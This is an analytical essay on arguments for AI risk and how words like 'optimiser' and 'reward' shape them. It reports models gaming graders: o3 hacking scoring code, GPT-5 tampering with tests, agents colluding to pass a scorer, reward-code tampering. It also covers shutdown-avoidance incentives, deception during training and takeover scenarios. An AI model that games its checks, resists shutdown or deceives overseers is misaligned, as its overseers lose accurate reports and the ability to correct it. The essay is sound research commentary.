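4. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to interfere.
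5. The network will therefore seize resources and stop people from turning it off.

In literal terms, the marked step starts from the fact that gradient descent changed the network's numbers until its error was low. This is equally true of a network that only sorts photographs of cats, so it does not show that the network compares possible actions. Showing that would take evidence about the network's behaviour or internal workings. The argument then shifts again, from a model that does some searching to the ideal agent, but a model could search for a good enough plan, carry it out and stop.

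It is hard to know how many people have reasoned this way. In *Dreams of AI alignment*, Turner (2024) lists "outer optimizer" and "optimization pressure" among terms that distort thinking about AI, and believes that much of the case for expecting AI accidents comes down to "subtle word games". One reader said that people mean different things by "optimizer", and suggested asking them for a typical example. Another agreed that the words are misleading but denied that the better arguments for risk depend on them. That reader has a point, because the best-known arguments for expecting single-minded AI don't rely on the word "optimizer".

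### The paperclip maximiser

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the most famous single-minded AI in a 2003 essay. Its highest goal is to make paperclips, so it turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. Bostrom used the example again in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he also argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal.

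Bostrom stipulates the AI's single-mindedness, and his story gives no reason to expect that training would produce such a system. But a thought experiment can still refute a general claim. If someone argues that any sufficiently intelligent system would realise that paperclips are pointless, one possible counterexample is enough. Whether the paperclip maximiser is possible is disputed, and Mitchell, for example, has doubts about inserting any goal into a general intelligence. As a forecast, the story is only as strong as the evidence that real systems resemble the one it describes.

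Bostrom also considers an AI that wants exactly one million paperclips. Even this limited goal may be unsafe, because the AI can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly. Suppose that success is worth 1 and the AI thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that it has miscounted. A further check that halves this doubt raises its expected utility by 0.0000005. If nothing else matters to the AI, it will use any quantity of the world's resources to make the check. If it also counts using those resources as a loss of 0.001, the loss is 2,000 times the gain, and it stops. The disaster therefore depends on the AI caring about nothing else, as well as on its being intelligent and wanting paperclips.

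### Omohundro's drives

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to protect themselves, keep their goals from being changed, improve themselves and acquire resources, unless their designers prevented it. His argument is that these behaviours are useful for achieving the systems' goals, not that the systems would have something like hunger, as the word "drive" suggests. For example, a chess-playing robot can't win games while it is switched off, so avoiding being switched off would help it win.

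Critics point out that chess programs have been superhuman for decades without resisting anyone. Defenders reply that these programs choose only among moves on a board and have no representation of an off switch. The reply is fair, but it limits their argument to systems that can understand and affect the world around them and have goals about what happens in it.

How strong the incentive is also depends on what else the system values. Suppose that finishing a task is worth 1 to it, that there is a chance q that people will turn it off first, and that preventing this would cost it c. Prevention pays when

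q > c

A single-minded system considers only how disabling the switch would affect its task. If disabling it is easy, c is close to zero, and even a one-in-a-thousand chance of shutdown is enough reason to do it. A system that also cares about obeying its operators has a larger c, and may accept shutdown even when q is 0.5. But a system with many goals and only a weak concern for its operators would still resist when enough was at stake. Single-mindedness therefore strengthens the incentive Omohundro describes, but is not required for it.

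### The argument from coherence

Another argument is meant to show that any sufficiently capable system will come to resemble the ideal agent. Imagine a system that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, strongly enough to pay a penny for each swap. A trader can swap the system's apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana, and the banana for an apple, which leaves the system with an apple again but three pennies poorer.

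In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent can compare any two gambles, never ranks them in a circle, and meets two further conditions on how it handles probabilities, its choices maximise the expected value of some utility function. The argument from coherence is that a highly capable system would not waste resources as an agent with circular preferences can, so it would meet these conditions and be a maximiser with all the dangerous incentives that Omohundro described.

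The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that maximising some utility function rules out no behaviour at all. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains why. Whatever an agent does, we can write down a utility function that ranks that exact history above every other. For a robot that does nothing but twitch, we could use

u(h) = 1 if the robot twitches at every moment of history h, and 0 otherwise

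The twitching robot maximises this function perfectly, but nobody would call it goal-directed. Even the fruit-swapper might value going round in circles. So the theorem alone cannot show that an AI will want resources or anything else in particular.

An agent can also avoid being exploited without meeting the conditions. Suppose an agent can't rank a holiday against a bicycle, and still can't when someone adds a dollar to the holiday. It might swap the holiday plus a dollar for the bicycle, and then the bicycle for the holiday alone, and so lose the dollar. It can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one it has already given up. The theorem doesn't apply to this agent, because it can't compare every pair of options.

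Defenders of the argument accept part of this. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's reasoning technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence still pushes systems towards consistently making certain outcomes more likely. Training could supply such a push. If developers score an agent on its results, one that goes round in circles or twitches will score badly, and gradient descent will remove that behaviour.

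This is a good reason to expect some goal-directed behaviour, but it rests on how developers train AI systems and little on the theorem. A complete argument has to show that the system has goals about future outcomes and that pursuing them well would be dangerous. Training on results supports the first claim, but it doesn't show that the system will have only such goals, because developers can also score how an agent gets its results.

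### Optimisers inside the network

Hubinger and colleagues tried to explain why training might produce a mesa-optimiser, their term for a network that does its own searching. Some tasks involve far more situations than a network could memorise answers for. A general search procedure is a compact solution because it works in every situation, so gradient descent may find it. The search needs an objective, and gradient descent favours any objective that leads to good behaviour during training. This could be the developers' objective or a different one that gave the same results in training. In a situation where the two diverged, a network with the wrong objective would use all its skill to pursue it.

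This offers a reason to fill the gap in the numbered argument, but no evidence yet. The main alternative is that training produces a large collection of habits, each active in certain contexts. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed one such view, shard theory, in 2022. On their account, training strengthens whichever internal processes were active when the behaviour scored well, and those processes then influence decisions in similar circumstances. A model might work hard to pass tests when it is writing code and try to be agreeable when someone is upset, with no single objective behind both.

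Experiments on behaviour often fit both views. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still ran to the right. The agent may have had the goal of reaching the right-hand end, or only a habit of running right. Evidence from inside networks can be more informative. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues found that a chess network represented moves it would make later in the game, which suggests it had learned to look ahead.

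Looking ahead in chess is much less than having one objective that governs everything a system does. Defenders of the learned-optimiser argument can reply that habits suited to familiar situations will fail on long, unfamiliar tasks, and that developers are training models to succeed at those tasks. Such training probably does favour general planning. But a planner could serve whichever tendency is active, as a travel agent plans trips for many customers. Improving the planner would make each tendency more effective without reducing them to a single objective.

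### The "hot mess" study

If an AI system had one wrong goal and pursued it well, we would expect its failures to resemble one another. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether they do. The title comes from a 2023 essay by one of the team, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who suggested that more intelligent entities behave less coherently. The researchers gave AI models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into two parts:

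error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, so it measures consistent mistakes. Variance measures how widely the results scatter around their average. Incoherence is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes are entirely scattered.

In the coding tasks, a result was a list of automatic checks that the model's program had passed (1) or failed (0). If a model passes a check in a proportion p of its attempts, the error for that check is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Take three imaginary agents, each of which repairs a program that has to pass ten checks:

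| Agent's failures | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the same two checks every time | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| B: each check in 20% of attempts | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| C: each check in 1% of attempts | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

Agents A and B make the same number of errors, but A's are consistent and B's are scattered. Agent C is 20 times as reliable as either but has the highest incoherence of the three.

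#### What the researchers found

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. Besides coding, they answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, and questions about safety, such as whether they would accept being disconnected. Incoherence rose on all these tasks as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Sonnet 4 answered one question about disconnection differently in nearly every attempt.

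Harder questions take longer, so difficulty might explain the pattern. Hägele and colleagues therefore divided the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate on average, but their errors were considerably more scattered. Instructing models to reason for longer slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers averaged, but did not change the bias. Averaging cannot correct an irreversible action that an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

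The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors than smaller ones. Their errors were less scattered on easy questions, but there was a noisy trend towards more scattered errors on the hardest ones. In a toy experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate, step by step, a procedure that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, so a greater share of their remaining error was scattered. The researchers also report a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, people, animals and organisations by intelligence and another group ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

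Hägele and colleagues take these results as evidence that future failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They exclude cases where developers train a model on the wrong objective, like the score that taught a robot vacuum cleaner to drive backwards. They believe their own tasks had no serious fault of this kind. Where the objective is faulty, they expect consistent error to dominate as models improve, because a better model will pursue that objective more reliably.

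#### Criticisms

The most detailed criticism came from the blogger RobertM in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. RobertM objects that readers will take "incoherent" in its everyday sense, although a model can have very high incoherence while making almost no errors, like agent C in the table. Such a model could pursue a harmful goal very effectively. A hot mess is a disorganised person who rarely gets anything done, so readers may also infer from the name that an incoherent model is ineffective, which the measurements don't support. This metaphor makes AI look less dangerous, and it needs the same scrutiny as the paperclip maximiser.

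A co-author agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence". In another reply, the team apologised for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post but defended the main result. They argued that developers are working hard to reduce the total error, whereas the study is about what the remaining errors will be like. And if a model's errors are scattered, any unwanted goals it pursues are less likely to be the same from one attempt to the next.

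The two sides also disagree about how model size affects incoherence. RobertM points out that in most of the experiments incoherence fell or stayed the same as models grew. The team's reply relies more on the toy experiment and the survey, but neither is strong evidence about large AI systems. A small network that cannot follow the procedure in the toy experiment has high bias because it lacks the ability, not because it has a different goal. The survey measured people's impressions. The finding about length is much firmer, and RobertM largely accepts it.

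But even this finding may reflect the questions rather than the model. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that some questions have plausible short arguments for only one or two answers but plausible long arguments for several. Longer attempts at these questions would then produce more varied answers, whichever model was answering. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule out this explanation.

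Another problem is that bias does not measure goals. A model that always picks the same wrong answer in a chemistry test may just have a false belief about chemistry, and a model with a hidden goal might behave well throughout the tests. The team answers that scheming would show up as bias, since a scheming model would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted. That is true only if the tests include situations in which the model acts on its goal.

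### Agents that keep to a goal

Other research shows that AI agents are getting much better at long tasks. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the longest horizon on METR's software tasks in January 2026 at about five hours. By March a newer model had reached about 12 hours, although the plausible range ran from 5 to 66 because the model could already do most of the tasks. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that abilities relevant to AI research are still improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure. Progress is also uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains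 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new tests of AI ability, METR's staff judged none of them useful.

This is compatible with the hot mess study, because time horizons measure how often agents succeed, while incoherence describes how they fail. Suppose an agent makes an unrecoverable mistake at random in 0.07 per cent of its steps. It will complete a task of 1,000 steps about half the time, which requires great persistence, but its failures will follow no pattern.

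Success on a long task is only indirect evidence that an agent keeps to a goal. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) tested this more directly by giving models a simulated share portfolio to manage and a goal to follow, then exposing them to pressure to abandon the goal. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly over up to 100,000 tokens (fragments of text), but every model drifted to some extent. The models more often failed to sell shares that conflicted with the goal than bought such shares.

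Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. They told the agents to maximise profit, while messages in the simulation urged them to reduce emissions instead. All the newer models kept to the goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. But when they took over a portfolio from an older model that had already drifted, several drifted too, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across versions of the test.

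In another version, Menon and colleagues switched the instruction halfway through from maximising profit to minimising emissions. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 regularly kept pursuing profit. This persistence looks more like continuing an established pattern than devotion to a goal, since another agent's history could lead the same models away from their instructions. It fits the view that context determines much of what a model pursues.

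Models also don't always use their full abilities in pursuit of a goal, the way a single-minded agent would. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measured what models could do on separate parts of a task, then checked whether they used those abilities when the task required all of them. It reports that most models did not use them fully, especially when they had to gather information.

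All these agents were pursuing goals assigned to them for a single task. The results don't show that a model has a goal of its own that lasts from one conversation to the next, or that it would sacrifice everything else to the assigned goal. The hot mess study also doesn't show that more capable systems will lack a lasting goal of their own. Its models date from 2025, its tasks had known correct answers, and its largest models were far less capable than those of late 2026. The team trusts extrapolation to more capable systems because trends in the size of errors have often continued as models grew. But a trend in how errors divide between bias and variance could change if developers altered their training methods, for example by rewarding agents for noticing and correcting their own mistakes.

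### Which arguments need single-mindedness

The risk arguments differ in how much they require of an AI system:

| Argument | What the AI must be like |
|---|---|
| It turns all available matter into one product | It has an unlimited goal that nothing else outweighs |
| It disables its off switch to remove a tiny risk to its task | It gives almost no weight to anything but the task |
| It takes control because people would otherwise stop it | It pursues an unwanted outcome competently for a long time, and cares too little about what people want |
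| It deceives its users in order to finish a task | It pursues the task competently for as long as the task lasts |
| It causes an industrial accident | It has control of something dangerous and makes a mistake |

Only the paperclip and off-switch arguments depend on the optimiser being single-minded. The argument that a small flaw in an AI's values could ruin the future is closely related, because it depends on the system searching very hard for the highest score.

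An argument for AI takeover need not assume that the AI is single-minded. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that overcomes obstacles and tenaciously pursues an outcome, whether or not it feels desire. In their account, it might kill humanity as a side effect or because removing humanity was a useful step. An AI could be this tenacious and still have several goals. People have many conflicting aims and have still driven other species to extinction.

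Disorganisation reduces what a system can achieve, but greater ability may make up for it. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* reports Sohl-Dickstein's suggestion that the capability an entity brings to an objective is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. A hypothetical system with a capability of 100 that applies 30 per cent of it coherently would then outperform one with a capability of 20 that applies 90 per cent, by 30 to 18. One commenter on RobertM's post makes a similar point about Google, which is probably less coherent but far more capable than when it had ten employees.

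If the hot mess result extends to more capable systems, it would most weaken arguments that require an AI, or many copies of it, to pursue the same unwanted outcome for months or years. Scattered errors would make the copies interfere with each other's work and give people more chances to notice. The result would weaken arguments about deception within a single task much less, because an agent needs to manage that only once, and it would not weaken arguments about accidents at all.

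## Reward, goal and other technical words with everyday meanings

Many technical words in AI, such as "optimiser", also have everyday meanings. When researchers speak of a model's goals, what it has learned or the reward it receives, readers may take these words to describe a mind. "Reward" matters most in arguments about risk. Training a model with rewards isn't enough to show that it will want them, as people do, although some researchers have drawn that conclusion. But a capable model may still come to pursue high scores, and recent models sometimes cheat to get them.

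### Calling a program UNDERSTAND

Programmers usually name the parts of a program after their purpose, and calling a routine SORT if it puts lists in order helps everyone who reads the code. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, Drew McDermott (1976) argued that this habit causes trouble in AI, because researchers name routines after abilities that nobody yet knows how to program. Someone who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needs to show. McDermott advised him to call it G0034 and then see whether he could convince anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding. The name could also describe what the code does. A researcher who thinks understanding consists of finding intersections in a network could call the loop NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER and let readers judge the theory.

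Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part of You* repeats one of McDermott's examples. A program contains the line IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND), so it seems to contain knowledge about happiness. Renaming one term gives IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which McDermott thought "looks much more dubious". Yudkowsky replaces every term, which gives G1071(G1072, G1073). He points out that nobody could now tell whether the line concerned happiness or hamburgers, because English-speaking readers had supplied all the meaning.

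In a summary with the same title as McDermott's paper, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, Paine (2009) notes that McDermott admitted to the mistakes he was ridiculing. Conniver, a programming language he had helped design, used the name CONTEXTS for multiple databases. He called this "dumb" because it implied that understanding a sentence in context would be easy.

Mitchell (2021) made the same criticism of modern AI in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. Her examples include an IBM executive's claim that Watson could read all the world's health-care texts in seconds, and a description by AlphaGo's lead researcher of what the program "thought" about its chances of winning. Mitchell also objects to the names of tests. When programs outscored people on the General Language Understanding Evaluation, headlines said that AI had overtaken humans at understanding language. The test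 covered only a few narrow tasks, and a program could do well on some of them by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions.

One defence is that such words are shorthand, and that IBM's scientists know Watson doesn't read as people do. Mitchell replies that the shorthand can mislead the public and can unconsciously shape how experts think. Her examples show that experts use the words, but not that the words changed anyone's beliefs, and experiments on lay readers have found that wording alone has little effect on average. She also objected to "learning" because programs often couldn't apply what they had learned in new contexts, but that objection is weaker now because language models do this much better.

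McDermott and Mitchell worried that words would make AI look more capable than it was. Alex Turner has used McDermott's argument to claim that words make AI look more dangerous than the evidence shows, and "reward" is his main example.

### What a reward does in one update

Suppose that developers are training a model to write code. A program that passes some automatic tests earns a reward of 1, and any other program earns 0. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the model has a single adjustable number, w, and only two options. It can write a proper program, or it can "hard-code" the answers, which means writing a program that merely prints the results the tests look for. The probability that it hard-codes them is

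p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w))

One update then goes as follows:

1. The model receives the task as text. Its number w is −2.2, so p is about 10 per cent.
2. A random draw with that probability selects an option. This time the model hard-codes the answers.
3. A separate program runs the tests. They all pass, so the reward r is 1.
4. The training program calculates how much a small increase in w would raise the logarithm of the probability of what the model just did. For hard-coding, this comes to 1 − p, or 0.9.
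5. The training program multiplies this by r and by a step size η, here 1, and adds the result to w. The new w is −2.2 + 1 × 1 × 0.9 = −1.3.
6. The next time the model receives a task like this, p is about 21 per cent.

In general,

new w = old w + η × r × ∂ log P(what the model did) / ∂w

If the tests had failed, r would have been 0 and w would have stayed the same. The reward is used only at step 5, as a multiplier in a calculation outside the model. The model doesn't receive r as an input, and w doesn't represent it. A language model has billions of adjustable numbers, and engineers add refinements such as subtracting an average score from r, but the reward is used in the same way.

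Even this tiny model drifts towards cheating. When it writes a proper program, the quantity in step 4 is −p, so a reward moves w in the other direction. If proper programs pass the tests a fraction q of the time and hard-coded ones always pass, the average change in w per attempt is

η × p × (1 − p) × (1 − q)

With p at 0.1 and q at 0.7, this is 0.027. It is zero if proper programs always pass and positive if they sometimes fail. Training therefore makes cheating more common whenever cheating scores better on average, even in a model too simple to want anything.

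### Does training produce a model that pursues reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that a trained model will probably not make reward its main aim. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that, if it could have only one, would reliably choose getting the reward over completing the task. He imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button each time the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever was going on inside the robot at the time, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it.

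Suppose the robot later finds out what the button does. It could press the button itself, but Turner asks why it would. Its training has strengthened processes concerned with rubbish, and none concerned with the button. If it has come to pursue clean rooms, it even has a reason not to press the button, since doing so would turn it into a robot that presses buttons instead of cleaning. Turner replaces "reward" with "cognition-updater" to make the point vivid. It sounds natural that a robot would seize a button to get reward, but the claim that it would do so to have its cognition updated needs an explanation.

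Training selects models that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this needn't mean they seek reward, because training selects equally for seeking anything that always accompanies it. If a robot is rewarded only for reaching a certain place, and that place contains the only red object, seeking red objects will work just as well in training as seeking reward. He also considers theorems proving that some reinforcement-learning methods end up with the highest-scoring behaviour possible. He argues that their conditions aren't met in practice, because an agent that tried every possible action in the real world would soon destroy itself.

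There is some evidence that experts have made the mistake Turner describes. Turner, who wrote a doctoral thesis on the theory of reinforcement learning, says he made it himself. He also reports that Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, told a workshop that reinforcement learning produces systems that maximise reward. Another commenter suggested that Bengio meant only that the training procedure searches for a high-scoring model, which is true. Turner insists that Bengio was talking about what trained models would do, but adds that Bengio later seemed to retreat. This is one side's account of a conversation, and Bengio may have had reasons that didn't depend on the word "reward".

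#### Why a capable model might pursue it anyway

In Turner's example, the red object and the reward always occur together. In practice, graders (the people or programs that give the scores) make mistakes, so the intended behaviour is not always rewarded. Suppose the grader accepts only a wrong answer in 5 tasks out of 100. A model that always tries to do the task well can have at most 95 answers accepted, while a model that works out what the grader will accept can have all 100 accepted. Critics of the essay therefore expect gradient descent to favour the second model, provided it is good enough at predicting the grader. The advantage may be small, and training may never produce a model that exploits it, but it is a reason not to treat reward as just one of many equally likely aims.

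Turner added a note in 2023 limiting the argument to training methods that adjust behaviour directly, as in the worked update. Other systems learn to predict how much reward each action will bring and choose the action with the highest prediction, so they literally select actions for their predicted reward.

Language models raise a further difficulty because they learn a great deal about reinforcement learning from text before developers train them with it. Unlike the robot, they can therefore already represent what a grader is likely to reward. If that representation helps to produce a high-scoring answer, the update can strengthen its influence. In 2022 Turner said he had not yet analysed this case. He has since accepted that it makes reward-seeking more likely than he had thought, although he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce reward-seeking unprompted.

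### Models that game their graders

Recent models exploit mistakes in grading. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 did so in about 30 per cent of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks where it could see the scoring code. On a larger set of software tasks, the figure was under 1 per cent. METR asked o3 ten times whether this behaviour matched what the user intended, and o3 answered no each time.

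In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions. A model could pass only by ignoring the instructions or tampering with the tests, so every pass was cheating. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the tasks in one version of the benchmark. On some tasks, stricter instructions greatly reduced the cheating.

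The behaviour has since appeared on a larger scale. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that OpenAI agents, many of them given impossible tasks, knowingly worked together to get a passing score from an automated scorer. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to investigate the "motives" behind the most serious ones.

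The usual name for this, "reward hacking", suggests that the models are trying to get the reward. But the cheating fits several explanations. A model may have a habit of making tests pass, or it may aim to satisfy whoever is grading it, or to raise the number that training uses. The worked update could produce the habit without any representation of reward. Some of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied also risked failing their own tasks to help the others cheat, which is odd for an agent that cares only about its own score. The agents were also taking a test, and a test score becomes a reward only if developers use it to update the model.

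Giving a model direct access to its reward provides better evidence. Carson Denison and colleagues did this in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), after training a model on a series of increasingly serious opportunities to cheat. The model altered the code that calculated its reward in fewer than one in 500 trials. This suggests that it had little tendency to pursue the number itself, though the model is now old and may have had other reasons to leave the code alone.

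Turner regards hard-coding and similar tricks as unintended ways of doing a task, and says his essay was never about them. The distinction is real, but his own definition of a reward optimizer makes it hard to apply. The impossible tasks forced GPT-5 to choose between following the instructions and passing the tests, which is close to the choice in that definition, and it usually chose to pass. Olli Järviniemi withdrew his review praising *Reward is not the optimization target* and later restored it with a clarification. He still agrees that it isn't true by definition that models pursue reward, but he thinks various forms of reward-seeking are very likely, and counts Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating on software tests as an example.

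A model may deceive people to get what it pursues, whether that is the reward, the grader's approval or a passing test. Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the training of AI from human feedback, included this in a warning he gave in Toronto in November 2026. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Christiano sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He fears that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, adds that Christiano has observed that models can recognise a test and already adjust to what they think the evaluator is looking for.

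Stated literally, this worry is that training strengthens behaviour that scores well, that people sometimes give high scores to behaviour they would reject if they understood it, and that a model able to recognise a test may behave differently outside it. There is good evidence for each of these claims, and none of them requires models to enjoy or crave reward.

*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano's definition of takeover, in which AI systems "pursuing goals" are in charge and nobody can stop them. Cheating on a test doesn't show that a model has goals on that scale. According to a summary of his interview in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expects better graders to work for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't think any single current method has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.

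### How much of the case for risk is a word game?

In *Dreams of AI alignment*, Turner extends his complaint from "reward" to "agent", "training", "learning", "power-seeking" and many other terms. He estimates that they led him to misdirect about 3,000 hours of work. But a list of misleading words can't establish his broader claim that much of the case for AI accidents is a word game. Someone would have to remove the words from the main arguments and show that the conclusions no longer follow. When a reader raised this point, Turner said that he was only mentioning the belief and had not meant the essay to support it.

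Another reader proposed criticizing arguments instead of word choice. Researchers use "expectation" to mean a probability-weighted average, and it would be tiresome to explain every time that they don't mean a feeling of anticipation. If a word has led someone to a false conclusion, a critic can restate the reasoning and point out the mistaken step. Until a critic does that, it is fair to assume that the speaker isn't confused.

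Turner largely agreed. He says he usually criticises a word only after talking to someone whose reasoning contains mistakes that match the word's misleading associations. Such conversations are some evidence that the words cause the mistakes. But people who already think of a model as a creature that wants rewards will also find "reward" a natural word, so the confusion may come first.

Another objection is that if a critic collects enough examples of bad reasoning, readers may stop trusting the people who reason well. The same reader argued that a field's success depends much more on its best work than on its average. This is right for the question of whether AI is dangerous, because one sound argument is enough. But the average matters when somebody cites the number of worried researchers as evidence, because their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears if many of them have relied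 on the same misleading word.

### Cotra's argument without the word "reward"

Turner's charge is best tested on a serious argument. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Ajeya Cotra argued that a takeover is more likely than not if companies race to build the most powerful models they can, if reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks is enough to produce models that can do science by themselves, and if the companies take only basic safety measures. Her example is a hypothetical model called Alex, which understands the world and its own training very well. Her central claim is that Alex will "play the training game", meaning it will do whatever its evaluators will score highly, even when it knows they would not want it.

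The table restates her main steps without the word "reward".

| Cotra's step | In literal terms | Does it still follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving people sometimes earns Alex more reward than honesty does | Graders sometimes score deceptive answers higher, and updates make high-scoring behaviour more likely | Yes, if the model tries such answers during training |
| Training pushes Alex to maximise reward, so it plays the training game | Updates strengthen whatever produced high scores, which could be a general policy of predicting the score and acting on the prediction | Perhaps. Narrower habits, such as flattery, might score almost as well |
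| Once Alex is powerful enough, it can get the most reward by seizing control | A model that always chooses what it predicts will score highest would take over the scoring if it could | Only if the model still chooses in this way when its situation is very unlike training |
| Negative reward for failed attempts teaches Alex patience | Low scores for attempts that people detect make such attempts rarer | Partly. The updates might instead weaken the tendency to make attempts at all |
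| If Alex has other motives, human control still gets in their way | The step doesn't use the word | It needs a model with lasting aims that human control would obstruct |

The first step is well supported, and the evidence of cheating since 2022 has strengthened it. Cotra is also careful with some of her words. She explains in a footnote that by "incentivized" she means only that playing the training game would earn more reward than the alternatives. She treats whether training would find that behaviour as a separate question, and gives reasons to think it would. One is that a general policy of predicting scores works on every task, whereas a habit such as flattery works on only a few.

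The third step loses the most, because "maximising reward" sounds like a single aim that carries over unchanged from the laboratory to the world. Cotra herself points out that it could mean caring about the number in a company's computer, about people entering a high number, or about people believing that Alex has done well. These aims would lead Alex, respectively, to seize the computer, coerce the people or deceive them. They all produce the same behaviour in training, so we can't tell from the scores which of them, if any, Alex has learned.

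Cotra's last step is meant to cover that uncertainty. She argues that if Alex has other motives, it will still be better able to act on them once humans no longer control it. She considers the possibility that Alex simply wants to help people. But graders make mistakes, so even a helpful Alex would have had to deceive them to score as well as its rivals. Its behaviour in training would then look like that of a model with quite different aims, and she sees no reason to expect the helpful one. Turner's point about red objects, that many aims fit the same training, weakens the claim that a model will pursue reward, but it supports Cotra here because it means that good behaviour in training is poor evidence of good aims.

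Her last step also relies on a weak assumption, that the model has aims large and lasting enough for human control to matter to them. The model might instead have a collection of habits, each active in its own setting, that includes no such aims. The name "Alex" makes this possibility easy to overlook because it suggests a person, and people usually have plans. McDermott would have used a label without that association, such as G0034.

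Turner and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disagreed about this argument in the comments on *Dreams of AI alignment*. Turner said that Cotra relies heavily on the word "reward" when predicting how a model will behave after training, and that without it, singling out particular long-term goals is harder to justify. Greenblatt answered that the argument would still hold if "reward" were replaced with a phrase such as "thing that resulted in reinforcement". However, he thought the word might make the argument look stronger than it is, and he considered the version about a number in a computer extremely unlikely. He also suggested that training a second copy of the model to watch for actions that people have labelled as bad might be a simple way to defeat this threat.

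Each of them is partly right. Replacing a word with its definition throughout an argument can't make a valid argument invalid, so Greenblatt's replacement preserved the logic. But it can make a premise look less obvious. "A model trained on reward will seek reward" seems to need no support, whereas "a model will seek whatever led to its reinforcement, even in situations it has never met" clearly does. Cotra supports this premise with her claims about general policies and faulty graders. Her argument therefore rests on more than its wording, but the literal version justifies less confidence in any specific account of what Alex would do.

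### What plainer words cost

Researchers could stop using "reward" if it misleads people, but the alternatives have problems too. Turner suggests replacing "optimal", in one of its uses, with "artifact equilibrated under policy update operations". He says that with practice such phrases become a single thought, but people also stop noticing what a phrase assumes as it becomes familiar. Readers who have to decode every sentence have less attention left for the argument.

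A replacement can be just as loaded as the original. "Cognition-updater" suggests that the thing being updated thinks, and Turner explains his theory by giving the learner thoughts in English, such as "The pizza shop is nearby". He acknowledges the risk of describing changes to a network this way, and concedes that "reinforcement" isn't neutral, only better than "reward". One commenter on *Dreams of AI alignment* objected more fundamentally that precise-sounding substitutes give the impression that we understand agents and beliefs when we don't. McDermott saw a similar danger in psychology. He thought the behaviourists, who tried to describe animals and people without referring to minds, had ruined the word "learning" by giving it a narrow technical sense.

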